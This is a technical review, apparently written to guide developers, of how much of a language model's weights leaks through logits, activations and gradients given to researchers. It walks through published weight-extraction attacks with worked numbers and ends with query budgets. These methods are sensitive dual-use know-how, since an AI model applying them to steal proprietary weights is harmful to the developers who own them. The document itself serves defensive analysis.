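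If a developer did compress it, low precision might even help an attacker. Rotating a matrix of 4-bit numbers almost always produces entries that 4 bits can't represent, so in principle only the true matrix would fit. Finding that matrix is an integer problem that is very hard in general, though Carlini and colleagues warn that particular cases may be easier.

Another defence is to disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's output matrix and fed them random numbers, so the model's width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes hiding the width by changing the logits with methods adapted from watermarking. Carlini and colleagues also suggested capping the number of biased queries per prompt.

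### What services return now

Ordinary customers now get much less logit information than they did in early 2024. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* reports that major models no longer support the queries used in the 2024 attack.

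Outside evaluators ask for access that would restore some of what providers removed. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 access, which includes log-probabilities, unlikely to be a significant security risk, and the counts support this view for the output matrix. A full set of log-probabilities for each of 8,192 prompts would reveal nearly everything that anyone has managed to extract about the example model from logits, amounting to 1.4% of its weights.

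### Why extraction has stopped at one layer

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they saw "no obvious methodology" for recovering weights beyond a single layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. Later work has not found one. A 2025 survey, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, calls complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. *From Models to Services* still uses the 2024 result as its example of recovering weights from a production model.

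*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) argues that the obstacle is "a property of the observation map", the way weights turn into visible outputs, rather than a missing technique. The output matrix is unusual because it turns a short vector into a much longer one, so the outputs constrain one another. A layer of the example model adds 8,192 numbers to a vector of the same length, so it has no extra outputs that would reveal its structure. This explains why the 2024 method fails on deeper layers, but it doesn't prove that every method must fail.

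Someone who only wants a copy of the model's behaviour may not need the deeper layers. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges logits in tables with a row for each prompt and columns for many possible continuations. In a wide range of models, a few rows are enough to approximate the others. Combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts can also generate a response to a different prompt. A developer who screens prompts for suspicious topics would have trouble noticing this method.

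*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that an algorithm with access to logits can learn to imitate such a model in a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the model's size. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a model with 8 million parameters, learned to write children's stories, though one contained the nonsensical phrase "soundly looked down the newspaper".

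The theorem requires the approximation error to fall much faster than it does in practice, as a large inverse power of the number of rows. On OLMo 2 1B, an open model, the error fell roughly as the number of rows to the power −0.1, so using 100 times as many rows reduced it by only 37%. The theorem also yields an imitation with a different internal structure, so its query count can't be converted into bits about the original's weights.

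An attacker needs to know a layer's input and output to write equations for its weights. Logits show only the last layer's output, and only up to an unknown transformation. A researcher who receives the residual stream after every layer gets both the input and the output.

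## What activation queries reveal

Researchers can access activations in three ways. They may read the residual stream between layers, read activations inside a layer (such as the values of its feed-forward neurons), or feed vectors of their own choosing into a block (the attention part or the feed-forward network of one layer) and read its output. One kind of access can reveal the weights thousands of times faster than another, depending mostly on how much of the computation is hidden between the input and the output.

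### Linear steps with known inputs

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices that multiply a vector. If a researcher sees both the input x and the output y = Wx, each output number gives her a linear equation in one row of W. A row has one unknown for each column of W, so to solve for W she needs as many input–output pairs as W has columns. The inputs must be linearly independent, meaning she can't get any of them by scaling and adding the others.

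Suppose W is a secret 3 × 3 matrix and she sees three pairs.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 4, 1) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (−1, 4, 5) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 4) |

If the first row of W is (a, b, c), the first numbers in the three outputs give her a + b = 1, b + c = −1 and a + c = 2. Adding these equations and halving the result gives a + b + c = 1, so the row is (2, −1, 0). The other rows are (1, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 4). She would learn nothing from a fourth pair. For example, the input (1, 1, 1) is half the sum of the three inputs she has seen, so its output must be half the sum of their outputs, which is (1, 5, 5).

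An observer can learn about the weights from ordinary prompts she didn't choose, as long as she knows what the prompts are and can read the activation vectors they produce.

In the example model, each feed-forward network ends with an output matrix that turns 28,672 neuron values into the 8,192 numbers added to the residual stream. A researcher who sees both sets of numbers for 28,672 tokens can solve for all 235 million weights. At 16 bits per number, each of those tokens reveals up to 131,072 bits about the matrix. Later tokens reveal nothing more about it, because she can already calculate the output from the neuron values.

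The other matrices in a layer have only 8,192 columns, so they need only 8,192 tokens. All 80 layers process the same tokens, so she can solve for them in parallel. A single prompt of 28,672 sufficiently varied tokens could therefore determine 68.5 billion weights, or 97% of the model. This supports Bucknall and Trager's claim that comprehensive access to activations makes the weights easy to infer, if "comprehensive" includes everything inside each layer. However, the reply would be easy to notice because it would contain about 8.7 million numbers per token, or 500 gigabytes in all, three and a half times the size of the weights.

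Those counts assume exact arithmetic, but the example model's software rounds its numbers to bfloat16, which typically changes an output by about 0.16%. Suppose the researcher collects twice the minimum number of tokens and finds the weights that best fit all the equations. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, her typical error per weight will also be about 0.16% of a weight's usual size. That amounts to nine bits per weight, more than the eight at which the example model loses little quality. Each token would then give her about 38,000 bits of information on the feed-forward output matrix, or 29% of what the matrix's output can hold.

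Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so activation queries would reveal some weights less precisely. Errors in those weights matter less, because the model rarely uses them. No known experiment has tested this on a large language model, so these figures are calculated rather than measured.

### A private layer on a public model

*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tests linear recovery at small scale, on text classifiers made of a public language model with a private final layer. If the developer has left the public part unchanged, the attacker can use it to compute the activations that enter the private layer, as with a retrained output matrix.

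One of their classifiers used Google's BERT-base, which has a width of 768, to label sentences as positive or negative. The private layer also adds a constant, so the attack needs 769 replies. With that many, the copy agreed with the original on every validation sentence. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two classes' weights, which consists of 769 numbers. Each reply therefore supplied one new number about the private layer, and by this count alone no attack could use fewer replies.

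The attack worked much less well when the developer had also trained the public part further on private data, because the attacker then knew the inputs only approximately. Even with 1,821 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 83% of sentences in a two-label task, where chance would give 50%. On a three-label task, agreement was only 44%. The extra training also raised the original's accuracy on the two-label task from 75% to 91%, so most developers would want to do it anyway.

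Screening prompts for odd text wouldn't have prevented the copying, because ordinary sentences worked better than nonsense strings. Querying the two-label classifier fine-tuned from BERT-base with ordinary sentences produced a copy that agreed with the original on 81% of real sentences, compared with 63% for a copy made with nonsense strings.

Activation access removes the protection that private training gave, because a researcher who can read the vector entering the last layer doesn't need to approximate it with a public model. Reading that vector also removes the ambiguity that logits alone leave in the example model's output matrix. A developer who gives logits to one researcher and the residual stream to another has to consider what the two could learn by combining the data they receive for the same prompts.

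### When the inner activations are hidden

Someone who reads only the residual stream doesn't see the neuron values. Suppose she has readings from just before and just after a feed-forward network in the example model. The network computes

y = Wₒ (silu(W_g x) ⊙ (Wᵤ x)),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Networks of this form are called gated, because the numbers in silu(W_g x) control how much of each number in Wᵤ x gets through. Every token gives 8,192 equations, so 86,016 tokens give as many equations as the block has weights. But the equations are no longer linear, since the unknown weights multiply each other and some of them are inside the silu function. The method that solved the 3 × 3 matrix doesn't work here.

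Having enough equations doesn't guarantee recovery. A nonlinear system can have many solutions, or one that nobody can find in a reasonable time. But being nonlinear doesn't keep the weights safe either, as a block with a single input and a single neuron shows:

y = c · silu(gx) · ux.

Suppose g is 2 and c × u is 3. The input 1 returns 5.285 and the input −1 returns 0.715. For inputs x and −x, the ratio of the replies is always eᵍˣ. Here x is 1 and the ratio is 7.39, so g is 2. The sum of the replies is g × c × u = 6, so c × u is 3. These two replies determine everything except the individual values of c and u, which no reply can reveal because of the scaling symmetry.

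The trick requires choosing the block's inputs. A prompt may happen to put the value 1 into the block, but usually no prompt puts in exactly the opposite vector. The trick also requires a block with only one neuron. In the example model, the replies add up contributions from 28,672 neurons, so the ratio no longer isolates any of them.

A researcher with known inputs could still train a copy of the block on the pairs she has collected. This should be much easier than training a copy of the whole model, because the residual stream contains each layer's input and output, so she can fit the layers one at a time. As with small networks, though, training may end at the wrong weights.

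### Attention heads

Attention has hidden steps too. A layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each decide which earlier tokens to draw on. For one head, write W for the matrix that scores pairs of tokens and v for the vector that turns a token into an output number. If the final token is q, the head gives token xᵢ the weight

αᵢ = exp(xᵢᵀWq) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀWq)

and returns Σ αᵢ xᵢᵀv.

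*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker who can send any vectors as tokens can recover W and v exactly. For example, suppose tokens are single numbers, v is 3 and W is 0.5. If the attacker sends only the token 1, that token gets all the attention, so the output is 3, which is v. The sequence (2, 1) returns 4.867. The two tokens would return 6 and 3 on their own, so the first must have an attention weight of 0.622 and the second 0.378. The difference between the tokens' scores is the log of the ratio of these weights, log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5, which here equals W.

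For tokens of d numbers, the method takes d replies to find v and d² to find W, or 67 million replies for one head at the example model's width. Many fewer may be enough, because heads in large models are usually narrow. In a head with an inner width of 128, W has only about 2.1 million independent numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that for a head with inner width r, the number of replies needs to grow only in proportion to r × d.

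Several heads are harder to recover than one, because the reply is the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same W, only the sum of their v vectors affects the reply, so no query can separate their contributions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, treat such heads as one and recover the rest. They send one unusual token followed by m copies of another. Increasing m dilutes the attention paid to the unusual token at a different rate in each head. Replies for 2H values of m are enough to separate the contributions of H heads. Further queries show which contributions belong to the same head.

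The total is 4Hd² − 2H + 1 replies, each a single number. For eight heads (H) and a width (d) of 128, that is 524,273 replies for 132,096 parameters, or about four replies per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, each reply reveals about four bits on average. Kim and Kim recovered every head in 100 random models of this size, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

However, they did so with 180-digit arithmetic. When they rounded the replies to 64-bit numbers and kept everything else precise, the method recovered two heads of width 3 to within 0.01 in 99 out of 100 models. With four heads it succeeded once in 100, and with eight heads it never did. They prove that small enough errors in the replies cause only proportional errors in the weights. But the factor depends on the model and the queries, and it varied by more than eight orders of magnitude in their tests.

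Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that their single-head method tolerates some error, but the guarantee asks for very precise replies. Suppose the width is 8,192, the smallest nonzero entry of v is 0.001, the overall size of W is 10 and the attacker wants W to within 0.1. By their formula, each reply must then be accurate to about a trillionth. Bfloat16 is accurate to two or three digits. (The formula gives a precision that is always enough, so an attack might succeed with less.)

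Both proofs also cover only a single attention layer whose inputs can be any real vectors. Their formula leaves out token positions, which affect the scores in the example model.

Reading the attention weights makes most of this unnecessary. The logarithm of αᵢ/αⱼ equals (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀWq, so each pair of weights gives a linear equation in one head's W, and each head's weights can be read separately. For a layer with 64 heads at the example model's width, Kim and Kim's formula gives 17 billion replies, while a researcher who reads all the inputs and outputs of the attention matrices needs only 8,192 tokens. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the formula doesn't account for how narrow the heads are and assumes that each reply is one number.

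### Curvature in a feed-forward block

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested an attack on the feed-forward blocks of small image classifiers they had trained. The classifiers had four layers, a width of 64, and 128 neurons in each feed-forward block. The attacker knows the architecture and can send any vector into one block and read its 64 output numbers.

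These networks use smooth activation functions, so there are no creases to find, but the output still curves. If a neuron's incoming weights are (2, −3), the curvature it adds to the output is some multiple of this table:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 4 | −6 |
| **x₂** | −6 | 9 |

Each entry in the table is the product of two weights. Someone who has the table can tell that the weights are in the ratio 2 : −3, but not whether they are (2, −3) or (−2, 3). The block's curvature is a sum of 128 such tables, in different proportions for each output. Hasan and Vassilev combine the outputs into 16 mixtures, then search for 128 directions that could have produced them all.

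Measuring the curvature at one point takes 2d² + 1 replies for a network of width d, or 8,193 for a width of 64. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between a recovered direction and the true one, where 1 is perfect. Average alignment was 0.919 for networks with the GELU activation function and 0.940 for those with SiLU.

These alignments can be converted into bits. A direction in d dimensions has d − 1 independent ways to be wrong, and an alignment of c shrinks the error in each of them by a factor of about √(1 − c²). That gives roughly

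(d − 1) × log₂(1 / √(1 − c²))

bits per direction.

| | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Average alignment | 0.919 | 0.940 |
| Typical angle between recovered and true direction | 23° | 20° |
| Bits per direction | 84 | 98 |
| Bits for all 128 directions | 10,800 | 12,500 |
| Bits per reply | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The last four rows are calculated from the alignments. They slightly overstate the leakage because the scoring pairs each recovered direction with a true one that it resembles, which would also raise the score of a random guess. Failed runs scored about 0.33, which is about five bits per direction by the same formula.

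A reply of 64 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 1,024 bits, so the attack extracted only about 1/700 of the maximum. Its rate is close to the one bit per query that Carlini and colleagues got from their largest ReLU network. The 128 directions describe 8,192 weights, so the 8,193 replies gave about 1.3 to 1.5 bits per weight, far fewer than a language model needs.

Hasan and Vassilev used even these rough directions to build a substitute for the block. They kept the recovered directions fixed and used 12,000 more replies to fit the rest. With the substitute in place, the classifier chose the same label as the original on 92.8% of images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. But they had replaced only one of the four feed-forward blocks and left everything else unchanged, so agreement could be high even with a mediocre copy. Matched neurons in the original and substitute blocks had correlations of only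 0.71 and 0.81.

The results depended heavily on the number of mixtures, although every mixture came from the same 8,193 replies. No direction in the GELU network reached an alignment of 0.9 with four mixtures, but 66% did with eight and 87% did with 16. A developer who measured the leakage using only four mixtures would have concluded that these replies were nearly harmless.

### Rounding and noise inside the model

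Hasan and Vassilev also rounded the block's outputs to four decimal places. The average alignment fell from 0.92 to 0.33, which is no better than guessing. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 had the same effect.

The attacker can get around both rounding and noise by moving her inputs further apart. She calculates curvature by subtracting nearby outputs and dividing by the square of the distance between inputs, so a small distance greatly magnifies any error. Raising the distance from 0.01 to 0.3 reduces this error 900-fold. It also makes the measurement less local, but this matters little because these networks curve gently. Alignment recovered to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise. If she has to try several distances, each requires another 8,193 replies.

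Four decimal places is still much finer than bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.008 apart, so the test doesn't show that the attack would work on a language model that computes in 16 bits.

### Gated blocks in language models

The blocks in that study had no gates, unlike those in the example model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) extends the approach to gated blocks taken from open language models. The method uses curvature to find candidate directions for the gates, then compares replies to x and −x, much as in the one-neuron example. The sum of the two replies shows the sign of each gate's direction, and the difference helps determine the sizes of the weights.

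The procedure was run on six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Each feed-forward block in the model has 1,024 inputs and 3,072 neurons. The full procedure took 28.5 million replies for three of these layers. The copies' outputs typically differed from the originals' by less than 0.001%, and between 84% and 97% of the recovered weights were within one rounding step of their stored 16-bit values.

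The attack recovered 6.7 million weights per layer. At 16 bits per weight, that is at most 3.8 bits per reply. Shi and Fu used only 128 of each reply's 1,024 outputs, to save memory. Recovering the rest of the output matrix would take few or no extra replies, because an attacker who knows the other two matrices can calculate the neuron values for any input, which makes finding the remaining output weights a linear problem.

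These results came from blocks that computed and returned outputs in 64-bit arithmetic. In four tests at lower precision, including 16-bit, the copies' typical output error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no copy reproduced every stored weight. An error of a few percent might be tolerable in one block, but errors could add up across dozens of copied blocks, an effect that tests on isolated blocks can't measure.

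If an attacker could see both the inputs and outputs of each matrix, 3,072 ordinary tokens would determine the same Qwen block in exact arithmetic. With the neuron values hidden, the best published method needed about 9,000 times as many replies, and the attacker had to choose every input.

### Which inputs researchers can send

An ordinary API accepts tokens and returns the model's final output. Shi and Fu point out that an attacker using such an API can't choose a block's inputs or see its outputs, and they don't know how to work out a single block's outputs from the final output. Their attack and the attention methods therefore don't currently threaten such services.

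A researcher who can read activations but not change them also sends only tokens. Tokens are enough for linear recovery, which needs inputs that are known and sufficiently varied. Even at the first layer of the example model, where a token's vector depends only on the token, the researcher can use 128,256 different vectors and needs 8,192.

The published attacks on hidden interiors need write access, which Charnock and colleagues include in their definition of white-box access. Researchers already use it on open models. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one prompt's run into another's to see which parts of the model cause a behaviour. An interface that allowed only patching would let users insert only vectors that some prompt had produced. In steering, researchers add a vector of their own to the residual stream, for example to make the model more polite. An interface that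 accepts any steering vector comes close to the access these attacks assume.

Each block in the example model rescales its input to a standard length, which is still an obstacle to extraction. Someone who writes to the residual stream can choose the direction of the block's input, and can reverse it exactly, but can't change its length. Shi and Fu's method needs inputs of very different sizes, with typical entries from 0.04 to 30, to separate the size of a gate's weights from the size of the other weights. Hasan and Vassilev also feed in their vectors after the rescaling step, because that step adds its own curvature. A developer could allow steering before the rescaling and refuse direct writes after it. Nobody seems to have tested how much harder this would make extraction.

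For read access, the choice of activations matters more than the number of prompts. Hurel and colleagues allow "selected" activations at their middle level but don't specify which. If a service returns the two factors that make up each neuron's value, but only for 100 neurons in one layer, a researcher can determine only those neurons' incoming weights, however many tokens she sends. Those 1.6 million weights are about 0.002% of the example model.

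## What gradient queries reveal

Researchers ask for three kinds of gradient, each a list of slopes. An input gradient has one number for each number in the input, which is 784 for a small greyscale image and 8,192 for one token's vector in the example model. An activation gradient is as large as the activation, so the residual stream of one token gives 8,192 numbers per layer. A weight gradient has one number for each of the model's 70.55 billion weights, but it can reveal much less than its size suggests.

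### Linear models

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that the gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x with respect to its input is always w, the full list of its weights. If the model converts w·x into a probability p with a sigmoid, the gradient is p(1 − p)w, and dividing by p(1 − p) gives w. For a model with 784 inputs, an attacker needs either 784 outputs or one gradient and its matching output. Each number in that gradient reveals a weight, so the reply reaches its leakage ceiling and a second gradient adds nothing.

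The output matrix of a language model is linear too. The logit for "Paris" is w·x, where w is one row of the matrix and x is the final vector, so the gradient of that logit with respect to x is the row itself. In the example model, each such reply gives 8,192 weights, or up to 131,072 bits, and 128,256 replies give the whole matrix. (Someone who can read x and all the logits needs only 8,192 replies, because those replies are larger.)

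Returning only gradients of a loss doesn't prevent this. If the loss is minus the log-probability of token t, its gradient with respect to x is

Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ − wₜ.

The sum is the same for every t, so subtracting the replies for two different target tokens on the same prompt gives exactly the difference between two rows.

### Differences between gradients in a ReLU network

A network with one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons and no constants computes

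f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ ReLU(Aᵢ·x),

where Aᵢ holds neuron i's incoming weights and wᵢ is its outgoing weight. Its input gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the neurons that are active at x.

Suppose the network is 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At the input (1, 1), only the second neuron is active, and the gradient is (1, 1). At (2, 1), both are active, and the gradient is (9, −11). Subtracting the first gradient from the second gives (8, −12), which is the first neuron's incoming weights times its outgoing weight. Gradient queries return these slopes directly, so the attacker doesn't have to measure them from outputs.

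Milli and colleagues pick a random line through the input space and repeatedly halve an interval whose ends have different gradients. Once only one neuron switches inside the interval, the difference between the gradients isolates that neuron. As in the attacks that use only outputs, this doesn't reveal the side on which the neuron is active. They determine the side using linear equations from another 2h outputs.

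Gradients alone are enough to find the signs in this network, although Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) write in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* that outputs are also required. Here f(x) always equals the gradient at x multiplied by x, so anyone who receives the gradient can calculate the output, and withholding the output adds no protection. At (2, 1), for example, the output is 9 × 2 − 11 × 1 = 7.

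Milli and colleagues prove that their method recovers an equivalent network with probability 1 − δ in

O(h log(h/δ))

queries, meaning that the count grows no faster than h log(h/δ). The number of inputs, d, doesn't appear, because a network with more inputs also returns longer gradients. The network has dh + h weights and each reply holds about d numbers, so any method needs roughly h replies. With single output numbers, it would need on the order of dh.

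For a network with 784 inputs and 128 neurons whose weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, the formulas in the proof give roughly 6,000 gradient queries for a 90% chance of success. The best published attack using only outputs took 2.97 million queries on a network of that size. If the gradient method recovered the weights as precisely as that attack did, it would get about 490 bits per query instead of one. Those 490 bits are only 1% of what a reply of 784 64-bit numbers can hold, because most replies only help to locate a crease. The figures for the gradient method are calculated from the proof, not measured.

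The proof also requires the neurons' incoming weights to be linearly independent, which is impossible with more neurons than inputs. The example model's feed-forward blocks have 3.5 times as many neurons as inputs. They also use a smooth activation function, so the gradient has no jumps to search for. Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to even one more hidden layer.

### Copies trained on gradients

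For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional image classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. Copying the same type of network on small colour photographs took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries.

The saving was only tenfold for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and gradients helped very little when the attacker copied VGG11 into a ResNet-18. Averaging each gradient over nearby inputs, a common way to make explanations clearer, made almost no difference. The experiments measured accuracy rather than errors in the weights, so they don't show how many bits each query revealed.

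### How many outputs a gradient is worth

Someone who can send any numbers as input can estimate a gradient from outputs by finite differences. She queries x, then changes one input at a time by a small step s:

slope in direction i ≈ (f(x with xᵢ raised by s) − f(x)) / s.

The two-neuron network returns 7, 7.9 and 5.9 for the inputs (2, 1), (2.1, 1) and (2, 1.1). The second and third outputs differ from the first by 0.9 and −1.1, and dividing these differences by the step size, 0.1, gives the gradient, (9, −11). The estimate is exact here because no neuron switches on or off between the three points.

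Estimating a gradient from outputs takes d + 1 outputs for a function with d inputs, which *Fast Quantum Algorithm for Numerical Gradient Estimation* gives as the minimum for an ordinary computer. If the function is smooth and its outputs are precise, the gradient of one output can therefore replace at most about d + 1 outputs, though it may replace far fewer for a particular attacker. In the ResNet-18 test, each colour photograph had 3,072 input numbers, so a gradient could have replaced about 3,073 outputs, but it replaced only about ten.

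One of the comparisons understates how much outputs reveal. When Milli and colleagues queried the digit network with random noise instead of images, the copy reached 84% after 10 gradient queries but only 71% after 10,000 output queries. At the exchange rate between the two, an attacker could have calculated the same ten gradients from 7,850 well-placed output queries, assuming precise replies. Some of the gradients' apparent advantage therefore came from where the output queries were placed rather than from what a gradient contains.

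Rounding breaks the equivalence. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bound the error of a finite-difference gradient by

√n × L × s / 2 + 2√n × ε / s,

where n is the number of inputs, L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and ε is the largest error in an output. A small step keeps the first term low but magnifies rounding errors in the second. The best step is 2√(ε/L), which leaves a bound of 2√(nLε).

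The table applies this bound to 8,192 inputs, with outputs just above 1, L = 1 and a true gradient of length 1.

| Output format | Largest rounding error | Bound on the gradient's error |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.0000000000000001 | 0.000002 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000006 | 0.04 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 11 |

In bfloat16, the possible error is 11 times as large as the gradient. If the software computes the gradient directly and then rounds it to bfloat16, each number is usually accurate to within a fraction of a percent. One such gradient can therefore reveal much more than 8,193 rounded outputs from nearby points, although both contain about 131,000 bits.

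Carlini and colleagues noted in 2024 that finite differences are also intractable on a model that accepts only tokens. Gradient access therefore gives a researcher slopes she couldn't measure this way through an ordinary API.

### Gradients inside the model

Activation gradients, like activations, give linear equations in the weights. If y = Wx, the gradient at x equals Wᵀ times the gradient at y, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A researcher who sees both gradients can solve for W once she has as many independent pairs of them as W has rows.

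Using gradients lowers the number of tokens needed to solve for the feed-forward output matrix, which has 8,192 rows, from 28,672 to 8,192. The other matrices in a layer already needed only 8,192, so a researcher with every activation and gradient could solve for the whole layer from a prompt less than a third as long as activations alone would require. This result comes from counting equations and assumes exact arithmetic, and nobody seems to have tested it.

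Li and colleagues tested a case where several layers lie between the gradient and the loss. In split federated learning, clients train the first layers of a model and a server trains the rest. A client sends the server an activation and a label, and gets back the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, but no prediction. When the server held five layers of a VGG-11 that was 91.9% accurate, a client could make a copy that was about 85% accurate without any of the original training data. When the server held many more layers, attempts to copy the model failed badly.

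Attackers who had some of the training data made copies with over 90% accuracy. But one of the most effective attacks did not use the gradients and instead trained the missing layers on that data, so a copy's accuracy is a poor measure of how much information the gradients leaked.

### Why a weight gradient is smaller than it looks

For a linear layer y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

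δxᵀ,

where δ, the error signal, is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. This is an outer product, a table of every number in δ multiplied by every number in x. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) proves the same formula for the linear layers in a transformer's attention.

Suppose W is a secret 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1). The input (3, 1) gives the output (5, −1). If the target is (3, 0) and the loss is half the squared distance from it, δ is the output minus the target, or (2, −1). The weight gradient is

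| | x₁ = 3 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **δ₁ = 2** | 6 | 2 |
| **δ₂ = −1** | −3 | −1 |

Any three of these entries determine the fourth. A researcher who knows the input and the target learns only the two numbers in δ, and she can add the target to δ to get the output. The reply therefore gives her the same two equations as the output would: 3w₁₁ + w₁₂ = 5 and 3w₂₁ + w₂₂ = −1. Although the reply has four entries, two equations aren't enough to determine four weights, so she needs a second query to solve for W.

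A weight gradient for a matrix with r rows and c columns has r × c entries, but for a single token only r + c − 1 of them can vary independently. For the feed-forward output matrix, that is 36,863 of 235 million entries. The activations and error signals for every matrix in the example model total about 11 million numbers, compared with 70.55 billion in the reply. If the software stores each number in 16 bits, a one-token reply can reveal at most about 178 million bits, although it is 1.13 trillion bits long. Conveying the whole model would therefore take at least 6,300 such replies, even though each one is as large as the model.

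Longer prompts weaken this limit because the returned gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. With T tokens, up to T(r + c − T) entries can be free, as long as T is no larger than r or c. For the feed-forward output matrix, a 100-token prompt gives at most 3.7 million free entries, or 1.6% of the total. With 8,192 tokens, every entry can be free.

Weight gradients also expose activations. The gradient of a weight matrix for a single token is an outer product, which reveals the vector that entered the matrix, up to scale and sign. A service that returned weight gradients but not activations would therefore withhold very little.

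### Gradient explanations and the missing results on language models

Some services return input gradients to explain which parts of an image affected a prediction. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) used such explanations to copy an image classifier without collecting any images. The attack trains a second network to generate images on which the copy and the original disagree. This training requires the original's input gradient, which MEGEX takes from the explanation. An older attack estimated the gradient from one extra output, obtained by changing the image slightly in a random direction, whereas a full estimate would take 3,073 outputs.

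The original was a ResNet-34 that was 95.5% accurate on small colour photographs. After 20 million queries, the copy was 92.3% accurate with explanations and 80.6% without. The older attack's developers had reported 88.1%, so the true advantage may be smaller. On photographs of house numbers, the copies reached 92.5% after 2 million queries with or without explanations. The copies were ResNet-18s, whose weights don't correspond to the original's, so these results can't be converted into bits either.

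*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, lists 13 studies of extraction through explanations. The targets were image, tabular and graph models, and none was a language model. Recent research on transformer gradients mostly has a different aim. *FedSpy-LLM* and *TIGER* (2026) study how a server that knows the weights can reconstruct a client's private text from weight gradients, whereas an outside researcher knows the text but not the weights.

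The recent attacks on feed-forward blocks don't use gradients. Shi and Fu don't give their attacker access to them, and Hasan and Vassilev estimate second derivatives from outputs. Gradients of Hasan and Vassilev's 16 output mixtures would reduce the replies needed for the same measurement from 8,193 to 1,040, but no one has published a test of this. No one has demonstrated a rate for gradient queries on a large language model.

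## Turning a leakage rate into a limit on access

A developer could justify a leakage budget with a short argument. The weights hold B bits, a thief needs at least a fraction f of them, and each reply reveals at most r bits. Someone who has received fewer than

fB / r

replies therefore can't have enough information to steal the model.

The logic is sound because a series of replies can't reveal more than the sum of their ceilings, even if the researcher chooses each query after reading the last reply. A thief is also very unlikely to recover all the bits she lacks unless the replies carry nearly that many. If she lacks m bits, every combination of them is equally likely, and the replies carry k bits, her chance of getting all m right is at most 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ. When the replies fall only 30 bits short, that is at most about one in a billion. Choosing values for B, f and r is the hard part.

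### How many bits a thief needs

With f set at 1%, the budget for the example model is 11.3 billion bits, or 1.4 gigabytes. That looks cautious, since an 8-bit copy, which performs almost as well as the original, is about 50 times that size. The budget would just cover the feed-forward network of one of the model's 80 layers, which would be of little use to a thief.

The margin disappears if the thief already has most of the model. If a company changes only 1% of the weights in a public model, the secret is no bigger than the budget. The secret is even smaller with low-rank fine-tuning, a popular way to adapt a model that takes little compute. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and only the thin matrices are new. If they are 16 numbers wide, the new numbers for all 80 layers of the example model come to 207 million, or 3.3 billion bits. A 1% budget is enough to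 leak all of them three times over.

B should therefore count only the bits that a thief can't get elsewhere. For a fine-tuned model, these are the differences from the public original. For a model trained from scratch, B may be closer to the 770 billion bits estimated for the example model after compression than to the 1.13 trillion in storage.

The right value of f is harder to find. A thief who has some of the weights could train the rest on her own data, using computing power to make up for the missing bits. The number of bits she needs to start with depends on how much she is willing to spend, so f isn't a fixed property of the model. A developer can only use judgement to pick a small value.

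### Demonstrated rates and ceilings

The argument needs a value that r can't exceed. A demonstrated rate shows only that r is at least that high.

The best demonstrated rate for full logit vectors is about 205,000 bits per query, from LLaMA 65B. At this rate, the 1% budget allows about 55,000 vectors. But that many vectors from the example model could carry up to 24 billion bits about its weights, twice the budget, even after allowing for dependencies among the logits. The rate also overstates what a thief could get today, because known methods learn almost nothing from logit vectors after the first 8,192 or so.

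There is no demonstrated leakage rate for residual-stream queries on a large language model, so a developer has no number to divide by when setting a query limit. Treating the missing rate as zero would allow unlimited queries, but its absence means only that nobody has published an attack.

A single paper can change the demonstrated leakage rate. Carlini and colleagues describe their 2024 attack as the first to steal any precise information about a deployed transformer. Before it, a developer would have put the demonstrated rate for the model's output matrix at zero, and applying a safety factor to zero would not have given a useful limit.

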